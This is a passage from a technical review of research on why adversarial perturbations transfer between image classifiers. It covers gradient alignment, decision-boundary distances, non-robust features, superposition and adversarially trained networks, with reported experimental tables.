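(The paper prints this ratio upside down, but its proof needs it this way round.) By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If k of those cosines are at least α, then kα² ≤ 1, and so k can't exceed 1/α². One can reach this limit by arranging k perpendicular directions evenly around the gradient, just as the three edges at the corner of a cube make equal angles with its diagonal. Each cosine is then 1/√k. The largest number of perpendicular adversarial directions is therefore:

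k = ⌊1/α²⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and k can't exceed the number of pixel values. If a step along the gradient would raise the loss by five times as much as necessary, α is 0.2 and k is 25. Each of the 25 directions is more than 78 degrees from the gradient. Doubling the budget halves α and quadruples k, so the count describes the budget as much as the network.

Tramèr and colleagues built these directions for MNIST networks with an L2 budget of 5, an RMS change of about 46 grey levels, and tested how many of them worked.

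| Networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the victim | Random mixtures that fool the source | Random mixtures that fool the victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

The fully connected networks shared more than half of the directions, and the convolutional ones about a seventh. The last two columns show that the space between the directions is mostly adversarial too. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples form large connected regions, and that regions with more dimensions are more likely to overlap between two networks. The overlap is not always large, as shown by the convolutional networks, which are closer to the ones people use for photographs.

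Another of their searches looked only at the small region around each image in which the source network is exactly linear. It found adversarial examples for 93% of the digits, but only 17% of them transferred, compared with 95% of those from an ordinary gradient step. The source network's exact local behaviour is evidently a poor guide to other networks, even though it is linear. The perturbations that transfer follow some broader trend in the loss.

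In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance from each of 100 CIFAR-10 images to the decision boundary in many directions. For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on until they had 50. They also measured the distance in 100 random directions within the space that these perturbations span.

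The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction. In an ordinary network, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.25 was enough to cross the boundary in the closest direction for 98 of the 100 images, and in the tenth direction for 89. At 0.5, the usual L2 budget, a perturbation in any of the first ten directions crossed the boundary for every image.

This result is stronger than the earlier count because the search starts with the closest boundary point. Tramèr and colleagues' directions all lean slightly towards one gradient, so they can exist even if the boundary is flat. A direction perpendicular to the shortest path to a flat boundary runs parallel to that boundary and never crosses it. A linear classifier with ten classes has only nine boundaries around the true class, so the search would run out of directions after about nine, unless the limits on pixel values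 interfered. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image, so linearity alone doesn't explain why there are so many adversarial directions.

Adversarial training sharply reduced the number of directions in which a small perturbation crossed the boundary. In a network trained with an L2 budget of 0.5, a perturbation of that size crossed the boundary in the closest direction for 28 of the 100 images, and in the tenth-closest for only 4. The boundary near the images was also flatter than in the ordinary network. Paiton and colleagues mapped each network separately, so their main results show that two networks' adversarial regions could overlap in many directions, but don't establish whether they do.

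### How far apart the boundaries are

Tramèr and colleagues measured the overlap by following straight lines away from each digit and recording where each model's label changed. The lines led towards an adversarial example, the nearest test digit of another class, or a random input. Along each kind of line, the boundaries of most pairs of models were closer to each other than either was to the digit, so the similarity isn't limited to adversarial directions.

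For two neural networks, the decision boundary of the source network (the one used to find the perturbation) was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. A perturbation about 20% longer than needed to fool the source network will therefore often fool both. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' tests, in which lengthening the smallest perturbations made them transfer much better.

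Both numbers are averages, so we can't tell from them what share of the digits would transfer at a given length. One source model, a support vector machine, was an exception, with much larger gaps in the adversarial direction. Tramèr and colleagues suspect the cause was how their implementation handled ten classes.

When the victim was adversarially trained, the gap grew only to 0.63. The source distance and the gap then totalled 2.27, less than half of the budget of 5. Tramèr and colleagues inferred that adversarial training had left the boundary roughly where it was and had mainly damaged the gradients that a white-box attacker needs. An earlier result supports this inference. The maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM images mislabelled 17.9% of the FGSM images made from its own gradients but 19.6% of those made from an undefended network's gradients, even though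 a transfer attack shouldn't beat a white-box attack.

The inference doesn't extend to adversarial training with multi-step attacks, which became standard later. That training does move the boundary, as the AutoAttack results in an earlier section and Paiton and colleagues' measurements show. Perturbations from ordinary networks therefore have little effect on models trained this way when the perturbation budget is small.

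### Moving images towards the other class

Some perturbations that transfer can be computed without a model. Tramèr and colleagues averaged all the MNIST images of 3s, did the same for 7s, and subtracted one average from the other. They then shifted each image by an L2 distance of 4 along this difference, moving 3s in the direction from the average 3 to the average 7, and 7s in the opposite direction.

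This fools a linear classifier because, to separate the classes, the classifier must give 3s and 7s different scores on average. The difference between the average scores is the dot product of its weights with the difference between the average images, so an accurate classifier's weights must point at least partly in the direction of that difference. Moving an image along that direction therefore changes its score. The distance needed to fool the classifier is about half the distance between the average images, which is short if the averages are similar.

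For other models, Tramèr and colleagues treated everything before the last layer as a function φ that turns the image x into features, which makes the score w · φ(x) + b. The last layer is linear, so the same argument applies to the average features of each class. The perturbation will transfer if moving the pixels towards the other class also moves the features towards it, without moving them too far sideways. They proved that the model will mislabel some of the images if the features move far enough towards the other class, but they didn't prove how many.

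| Model | Accuracy, original digits | Accuracy, shifted digits | Meets the condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

A quadratic model uses products of pairs of pixels as well as single pixels. The condition holds for its features on this dataset, so every accurate quadratic model has the same weakness as every accurate linear one. The convolutional network doesn't meet the condition and was much harder to fool, but it still mislabelled 24% of the shifted digits.

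The shifts were large, since an L2 norm of 4 is an RMS change of about 36 grey levels. Some of the shifted images show a faint trace of the other digit, though people can still read them correctly. The experiment shows that the training data alone can contain a direction that fools several kinds of model.

### A dataset on which transfer fails

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a case in which two accurate models are both easy to fool, but adversarial examples do not transfer between them.

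In one experiment, linear and quadratic models distinguished 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and adversarial examples with an L2 norm of 4 transferred between the models more than 60% of the time. Two pixels in the centre of every image were then altered, with negative values allowed, so that they had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7.

The linear model can't use this clue. Each pixel is positive in some 3s and some 7s, so neither predicts the label by itself, and no weighted sum of the two separates the classes. The quadratic model can multiply the two pixels. Their product is negative for every 3 and positive for every 7, so its sign predicts the label perfectly.

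After training on these images, both models were still easy to fool, but with different perturbations. An ordinary gradient step fooled the linear model, while changing the centre pixels to flip the sign of their product fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both models.

So perturbations don't necessarily transfer between two vulnerable models, even when both take the same pixels as input and are trained on the same images. The models also have to rely on some of the same patterns. The example is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way. It gives defenders some hope, because a model that is easy to fool with perturbations computed from its own gradients might still resist those made on other models.

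### Predicting the victim's loss

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the comparison of gradients into a formula. Let g_s be the surrogate's gradient, g_v the victim's, and θ the angle between them. Under an L2 budget, the attacker's best single step is ε · g_s/‖g_s‖₂. To first order, it raises the victim's loss by:

Δloss = ε · (g_s · g_v) / ‖g_s‖₂ = ε · ‖g_v‖₂ · cos θ

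A white-box attacker would increase the victim's loss by ε · ‖g_v‖₂, so cos θ is the fraction of that increase that the transferred perturbation produces. Under an L∞ budget, the transferred perturbation increases the loss by ε · sign(g_s) · g_v.

In the earlier example, the victim's gradient is (0.30, −0.10, 0.02) and the budget is 0.04. If the surrogate's gradient is (0.10, −0.20, 0.20), the cosine between the two gradients is 0.57. An L2 step computed on the surrogate raises the victim's loss by 0.007, compared with 0.013 for a white-box step. An L∞ step raises it by 0.017, the same as a white-box step, because the two gradients have the same signs. A surrogate can therefore work better for one norm than for the other.

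Demontis and colleagues identified three quantities that should affect transfer: the size of the victim's gradient, the alignment cos θ, and the variability of the surrogate's loss. To measure variability, one trains the surrogate on several samples of the data and records how much its loss at a given point changes. If the loss changes a lot, the attack is probably moving toward a local maximum that exists only in one version of the surrogate.

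They tested these ideas on MNIST 8s and 9s, training the victims on 5,900 digits and the surrogates on a different 5,900. For each learning algorithm, they compared a simple version with a more complex one. The simple versions, which had stronger penalties on their weights or shallower trees, made better surrogates. Their losses varied less, and they worked almost as well with only a fifth of the training digits. Simple victims had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Across pairs of models, the cosine between the two models' gradients correlated with the ratio of the victim's error rate under transfer to its error rate under a white-box attack, as the formula predicts.

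Demontis and colleagues point out that gradient size is useful only for comparing versions of the same kind of model. In their tests, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool. Doubling all of a classifier's scores doubles the gradient of its logit margin without changing any label. DeepFool's estimate of the distance to the boundary avoids this problem because it divides the margin by the size of that gradient. In a linear model, a transferred L2 perturbation works if ε · cos θ is larger than that distance, the same comparison made above for the ImageNet networks.

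An image's distance from the target model's decision boundary also helps explain why transfer often works better in one direction than the other. The cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate, so alignment alone would make transfer equal in both directions. In Liu and colleagues' one-step test, ResNet-152 correctly labelled 25% of the images made on GoogLeNet, but GoogLeNet correctly labelled only 12% of those made on ResNet-152. GoogLeNet was also less accurate under random noise of the same size (67%, compared with 83% for ResNet-152), so its boundaries are probably closer in most directions.

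Matching gradients cannot explain transfer to a model that has no gradient, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Demontis and colleagues found that small perturbations from most other models fooled random forests. One tree branched on whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack changed the tree's prediction by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Thresholds in trees are often very close to the values for black or white, and an L2 attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so it is likely to cross at least one threshold on every path. When Demontis and colleagues repeated the tests on malware detectors with an attack that changed only a few inputs, the random forests were much harder to fool.

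### Bounds from similarity and smoothness

Later work studied the same two properties, the size and direction of the gradients, in deep networks. *Reducing Adversarial Example* compares the two networks' Jacobians, which contain the derivative of every output with respect to every pixel value.

 The sizes of these Jacobians and the cosine between them reliably predicted transfer in that 2019 paper.

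*TRS* (2021), which uses gradient similarity to design more robust ensembles, gives a lower bound on the probability of transfer:

P(transfer) ≥ C − k · √(1 − S)

S is the similarity of the two models' loss gradients, and C and k depend partly on how smooth the models are. A model is smooth if its gradient changes slowly from one image to a nearby one. In less smooth models, C is smaller and k is larger, so the guarantee is weaker. This makes sense because if the gradient changes quickly along the perturbation, its value at the original image is a poor guide to the loss at the end. The link to smoothness also fits the evidence that simple models and slightly robust networks make good surrogates.

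The bound is of little use for ordinary ImageNet networks. If S is about 0.02, like the cosines Liu and colleagues measured, the square root is 0.99, and the bound is almost the same as for perpendicular gradients. Yet large perturbations transfer between those networks most of the time. A lower bound also can't show that a defence works. Making an ensemble's gradients less alike reduces the transfer that the theorem guarantees, but actual transfer could still be much higher.

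## How shared features in the data explain transfer

The training images may explain why separately trained networks develop the same weaknesses, with nearby decision boundaries and partly aligned gradients. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary images contain faint patterns that do predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Networks that train on similar images learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them for one network often fools the others too.

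### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker changes every image, within the budget, to make it as misleading as possible:

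average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images but stops being useful when an attacker alters them. Suppose "has pointed ears" has an average of 0.7 and the attacker can lower it by 0.1. This feature is robust because it is still useful at 0.6. If a faint texture has an average of 0.8 but the attacker can lower it by 1.5, it falls to −0.7 and indicates the wrong class.

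A simple model with two bell-shaped classes shows why an accurate classifier would rely on such a texture. The best linear classifier weights each independent direction by its class average divided by its variance. If direction A has class averages of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and direction B has averages of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, A gets a weight of 1 and B gets a weight of 40. A classifier that uses only A is right 84% of the time, and the average image is 1 unit from its boundary. A classifier that uses both is right 98.7% of the time, but the average image is only 0.125 units from its boundary. Training for accuracy therefore favours B. Ilyas and colleagues prove that in this model, adversarial training acts as if the variances were larger, which reduces the weight on directions like B.

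### Learning from wrong labels

If adversarial perturbations change useful features, a network should be able to learn from the perturbations alone. Ilyas and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. Train an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new label t for each training image and perturb the image, within an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network answer t.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label t, so that a picture of a cat might now have the label "deer".
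4. Train a new network from scratch on these images only.
5. Test it on unaltered test images with their correct labels.

In one version, the label t was random; in the other, it was always the next class on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". Both versions were also run on part of ImageNet, with the classes merged into nine groups such as dogs and birds. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on unaltered test images.

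| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be 10% and 11% accurate. The last row is the most striking, because a network that learned from what people can see in those pictures would label every cat a deer and get almost every test image wrong. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second would have learned quirks that don't help classify ordinary images.

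The random-label result is weaker evidence for non-robust features than the fixed-label result. A perturbation towards "deer" might add faint visible deer features, and with random labels the original picture's features have no systematic relationship to the new label that would counteract them. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 images using only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy with the random labels, so such traces could account for part of the 63.3%. With the fixed labels it reached 6.8%, which is below chance, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of that result.

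In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. To replace each image, they started from a random training image and changed it until the robust network's second-to-last layer responded to it as it did to the original. Ordinary training on these replacements gave a network with 85.4% accuracy on normal test images and 21.9% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.5. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 0%, and adversarial training gave 90.8% and 70.9%. Changing the data alone therefore produced some robustness, though much less than adversarial training did.

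Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-label images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled normally trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the fixed-label images were also easier to fool. Shared non-robust features would produce this pattern, and would also explain why Tramèr and colleagues found overlapping sets of adversarial directions. But five architectures is a small sample, and an architecture similar to ResNet-50 could learn more from these images and be fooled more often for some other reason.

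### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples don't fit this explanation. The attack perturbs an image so that a ResNet-18, f, gives a chosen wrong label t while ten other ResNet-18s, f₁ to f₁₀, keep giving the true label y. Each step lowers the sum

loss(f, x, t) + average of loss(fᵢ, x, y)

Nakkiran then tested the images on a new ResNet-18 and repeated the fixed-label experiment with them. In that experiment, a network trained on the relabelled images classified unaltered test images. "Correct" in the table is how often it gave the true label, and "shifted" is how often it gave the next class, as it would if it had learned from the visible object.

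| Attack | Fools f | Fools a new network | Correct | Shifted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

All the attacks were targeted, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 (L∞) and 2.5 (L2). Nakkiran's perturbations fooled f almost every time, but they did not transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about the target class.

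The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They saw Nakkiran's result as support for their account of transfer, because the same change removed both the transfer and the learning. When they added Nakkiran's images to their comparison of the five architectures, the new point fell on the existing trend line.

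That reading is fair, but the way the images were constructed makes the result less surprising. Keeping ten networks confident in the true label probably adds non-robust features of the true class to the image. The relabelled cat images then link both the visible and the faint features of cats to "deer", so a new network trained on them would be expected to learn the shifted label. The experiment shows that an attacker can fool one network without adding features of the target class that other networks recognise, though the perturbations may still contain features of some kind.

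Engstrom and colleagues also argued that networks trained on the fixed-label images learn the faint features better than the visible ones. Nakkiran's results only partly support this. With ordinary PGD, the networks predicted the correct label more often than the shifted one under the L2 budget, but less often under the L∞ budget.

Nakkiran also built a dataset whose only real pattern is robust. Each image is all black or all white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values centred on −1 and 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones, changed its prediction on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Overfitting can therefore create adversarial examples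 even when the data contains no non-robust features.

Another objection is that the relabelling experiment merely copies the first network's knowledge into the second. Eric Wallace raised a version of this, pointing out that networks can also learn from ordinary images with a model's mistaken labels. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the second network copies features from the first, but copied features help on real images only if they predict the label. For example, if a moderately accurate network calls green pictures "frog", a new network trained on those answers will learn to link green with frogs, which helps on real images only because frogs often do appear against green.

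It is less clear how general these features are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested them with methods that learn from unlabelled images: contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same picture; masked image modelling, which trains it to fill in hidden patches; and diffusion models. Non-robust features were of little use to any of these methods, while robust and natural features remained useful. The paper calls non-robust features shortcuts tied to one way of training. These shortcuts could still explain transfer between ordinary classifiers, since nearly all of them learn from labels.

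### Superposition: more features than dimensions

A second explanation concerns how networks store what they learn. A layer that outputs 512 numbers may represent thousands of concepts, each as a direction in the space of those numbers. Researchers who study the inside of networks call these concepts features, a slightly different use of the word. At most 512 directions can all be at right angles to one another, so if there are more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and it works because most features are absent from any one image.

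If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1, the layer's output is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … . The next layer can measure feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ:

reading of feature j = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

Interference is the sum of the contributions that other features make to a feature's reading when their directions aren't perpendicular to its own. Suppose a model represents three features in two dimensions, with directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (−0.6, 0.8). The image's representation h is the sum of these directions weighted by the features' strengths, each reading is the dot product of h with a direction, and the largest reading decides the label. An image with strengths 0.6, 0.5 and 0 gives h = (0.6, 0.5) and readings of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.04, so the label is class 1. If an attacker raises the third feature's strength to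 0.1, h becomes (0.54, 0.58) and the readings become 0.54, 0.58 and 0.14. The label changes to class 2, although the first feature is still the strongest in the image. With three dimensions and perpendicular directions, the readings after the attack would have been 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the label would have stayed the same.

Whether this perturbation transfers depends on the directions another network uses for its features. If its third direction is (0.8, −0.6), the same change gives h = (0.68, 0.44), which favors class 1. If its three directions are evenly spaced, 120 degrees apart, raising the third feature lowers the first two readings equally, so the gap between them stays the same. If its directions are the original three rotated by the same angle, every dot product is unchanged and the attack works as before.

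### Testing superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (August 2025) varied superposition in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when the features are rarer. Vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, making the small networks store fewer features per dimension.

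Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, because nobody has a method for changing superposition directly in a real network. They measured superposition indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's output from a few features in a long list. The reconstructions were more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which suggests less superposition. PGD images also activated 351 features on average in the last group of layers, compared with 126 for unaltered images, as expected if attacks work by switching on many interfering features. However, FGSM images activated only 128, so interference on this scale doesn't seem to be necessary for every attack. Gorton and Lewis didn't test transfer directly.

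A study that first appeared in October 2025 did. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. They could therefore check that an attack changed the network's answer but not the correct one. For their linear networks, the best L2 perturbation to turn class j into class k changes the evidence for class i in proportion to

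vᵢ · (v_k − v_j)

In the example with three features, the formula for turning class 1 into class 2 gives a perturbation of −1, 1 and 1.4, so the attacker should change the third feature most, even though it is irrelevant. PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

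Stevinson and colleagues then changed which inputs tended to be active together and compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

| Inputs active together | Arrangement of features | Attacks that transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, beyond chance | Differs from network to network | 5% |
| Pairs of classes | Partly fixed | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a ring | Nearly the same, apart from rotation | 98% |

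All of these networks solved the task well and were easy to fool, yet in the first row their attacks hardly transferred. So learning the same features from the same data isn't enough. The networks also have to arrange those features alike, and correlations in the data can make them do so. This also complicates the neat division in which features transfer and bugs don't. The interference is arguably a flaw in the networks, since the correct label depends only on the evidence, but it transfers when the data push every network into the same flaw. (The correlated inputs do contain extra clues to the label, so the feature account isn't ruled out here.)

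Evidence from real images is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and tested whether interference in that layer predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was 0.16, so interference near the output probably explains little about attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. Interference in earlier layers may matter more, but it is harder to measure because researchers first have to find the features. Different training runs did produce similar interference patterns, which transfer would require, but the transfer rates were measured on the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary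 for adversarial examples.

The two explanations may also be parts of a single explanation. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network abandon non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to store. Its tests include an artificial dataset in which every feature is designed to be either robust or non-robust. If the proposal is right, the drop in superposition that Gorton and Lewis measured in robust ResNets could be a side effect of losing non-robust features, rather than the reason those networks are harder to fool.

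### Perturbing pixels and perturbing representations

Even when networks share features, a perturbation of one network's internal representation usually doesn't work inside another. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Suppose a network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the representation, a list of numbers, and w holds the final weights. A second network can have a rotated representation and weights rotated to match, so that it gives the same output for every image. Any change to the pixels then affects both outputs equally. But a change δ made directly to the representation shifts the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation between the two representations.

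For a random rotation and the best L2 perturbation, the ratio of the second shift to the first is the cosine of the angle between two random directions. This ratio is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its typical size is about √(2/(πH)). With H = 512, the typical size is 3.5%, and the chance that the second shift is at least a fifth as large as the first is below 1 in 10,000.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on ten ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. They searched for a single perturbation that would make the networks assign all 20 images of one class to another class, adding it either to the pixels or to the output of an inner layer. The pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the ones used to make them, or slightly less well. The inner-layer perturbations worked on the networks used to make them but mostly failed on new ones,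 even when the search used seven networks at once. Those made at the first layer occasionally transferred a little, perhaps because the networks' representations are still similar there.

The pixel result may overstate ordinary transfer. The smallest L∞ budget was 0.25, which is 64 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation that large could contain a visible pattern of the target class, and any accurate network might respond to it.

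The failure of the inner perturbations to transfer is consistent with shared features. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function of the image, and two networks can compute the same function while storing the result in different directions. The failure is also consistent with the superposition account, because rotating all the directions together leaves the interference unchanged, and with attacks such as FIA, which choose their target inside the surrogate but change only pixels. It does rule out the idea that independently trained networks share an internal code that an attacker can reuse directly.

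The mathematical argument also assumes that both networks give the same output for every image, including perturbed ones. Real networks agree on most ordinary images, but an explanation of transfer has to show why they would also agree on adversarial ones.

Gupta and colleagues showed that representation attacks can transfer between models whose representations are closely aligned. They fine-tuned one language model in several ways, and the resulting versions had representations with cosine similarities above 0.9. Internal perturbations transferred consistently between these versions, but almost always failed to transfer between independently developed language models, whose cosine similarities were below 0.05.

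### What robust networks share

Non-robust features may not be the only source of transfer. Adversarial training discourages a network from using them, but *Defense That Attacks* argues that perturbations can still transfer readily between networks trained this way. According to the paper, these robust networks concentrate on the same meaningful parts of an object, so an attack on one has to disturb those parts and therefore affects the others too.

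In July 2026, Wang and colleagues measured this overlap in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. For each pixel value, they recorded whether the input gradient was clearly positive, clearly negative or close to zero, and compared these maps between networks. The similarity was consistently positive between robust networks, even those with different architectures, but near zero when either network was ordinary.

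They also used PGD with a budget of 4/255 to test transfer between four adversarially trained networks. The table gives success rates on images that every network had labelled correctly, with the white-box results on the diagonal.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT | Swin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
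| Swin | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

Perturbations made with plain PGD on one robust network fool other robust networks on an average of 5.8% of images, so a robust network is still good protection against a perturbation made on another. The claim that these networks share a weakness depends on measuring transfer relative to white-box success. On average, the transferred perturbations succeed 18% as often as white-box ones. PGD perturbations made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks on only 2.8% of images.

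Between ordinary networks at this budget, OPS succeeds about five times as often as PGD, but between robust networks its success rate is 5.9%, almost the same as PGD's. This may be because a robust network has few surrogate-specific details left for OPS's averaging to remove.

A similar test paired each of three robust image encoders with the same language model to answer questions about pictures. Perturbations made on one robust encoder succeeded on the others 6% to 12% of the time, compared with 13% to 14% for white-box attacks. Perturbations made on CLIP, an ordinary encoder of the same design, succeeded on the robust ones less than 1% of the time. Relative to the white-box rates, perturbations transferred much better between the robust encoders than between the classifiers. However, the robust encoders are all adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so their common starting point may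 explain some of this transfer.

These results suggest a broader version of the feature account, in which networks can share robust features as well as non-robust ones. Ordinary networks can use many different non-robust features, so two of them may share only some, and a small perturbation made on one often fails to fool the other. Robust networks have fewer features available and share more of them, but reversing each feature takes a larger perturbation.

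### Predictions that separate the accounts

If transfer comes from useful features, a new network should be able to learn about the target class from perturbations that transfer, but not from those that don't. The relabelling experiments support both predictions. They are evidence against the idea that transferable perturbations exploit only quirks of one network, but they don't show whether transfer comes from useful features or from superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that interfering features would also give a new network something useful to learn.

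Varying the amount of superposition while keeping the data the same would help distinguish the two explanations. The superposition account predicts that networks with more room for their features should be harder to fool, even if they learn the same non-robust features. This held in the small artificial networks. In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues changed the width of one layer and found the expected change in the structure of the attacks. Measuring how transfer rates change with width would be a more direct test.

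The reverse experiment would keep the features the same and change how often they occur together. If superposition causes transfer, transfer should change a lot, while under the feature account there is no obvious reason for it to change. The jump from 5% to 98% is the best evidence that superposition causes transfer, but it comes entirely from artificial data. Reproducing it with photographs would require controlling which visual features appear together, perhaps by composing scenes from separate objects.

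If non-robust features are shortcuts that only labelled training produces, perturbations should transfer poorly between networks that learned with labels and networks that learned without them. The work on self-supervised learning tested whether the features were useful, not whether perturbations transfer between these networks. DSVA's success in the 2026 benchmark is some evidence against the shortcut explanation, since its generator trained against transformers that had learned without labels but still fooled ordinary convolutional networks. The perturbation budget was 16/255, though, so a test at 4/255 would be more informative about shared features.

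Under both accounts, networks with more similar training should share more weaknesses, so both are compatible with the deepfake experiments, in which common pretraining and data raised transfer. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same design may have similar boundaries near an image, while detectors with the same data may learn the same non-robust cues, but they didn't measure gradients or representations. Comparing the interference patterns of their 60 detectors would show whether similar patterns still predict transfer among pairs with equal overlap in design, pretraining and data.
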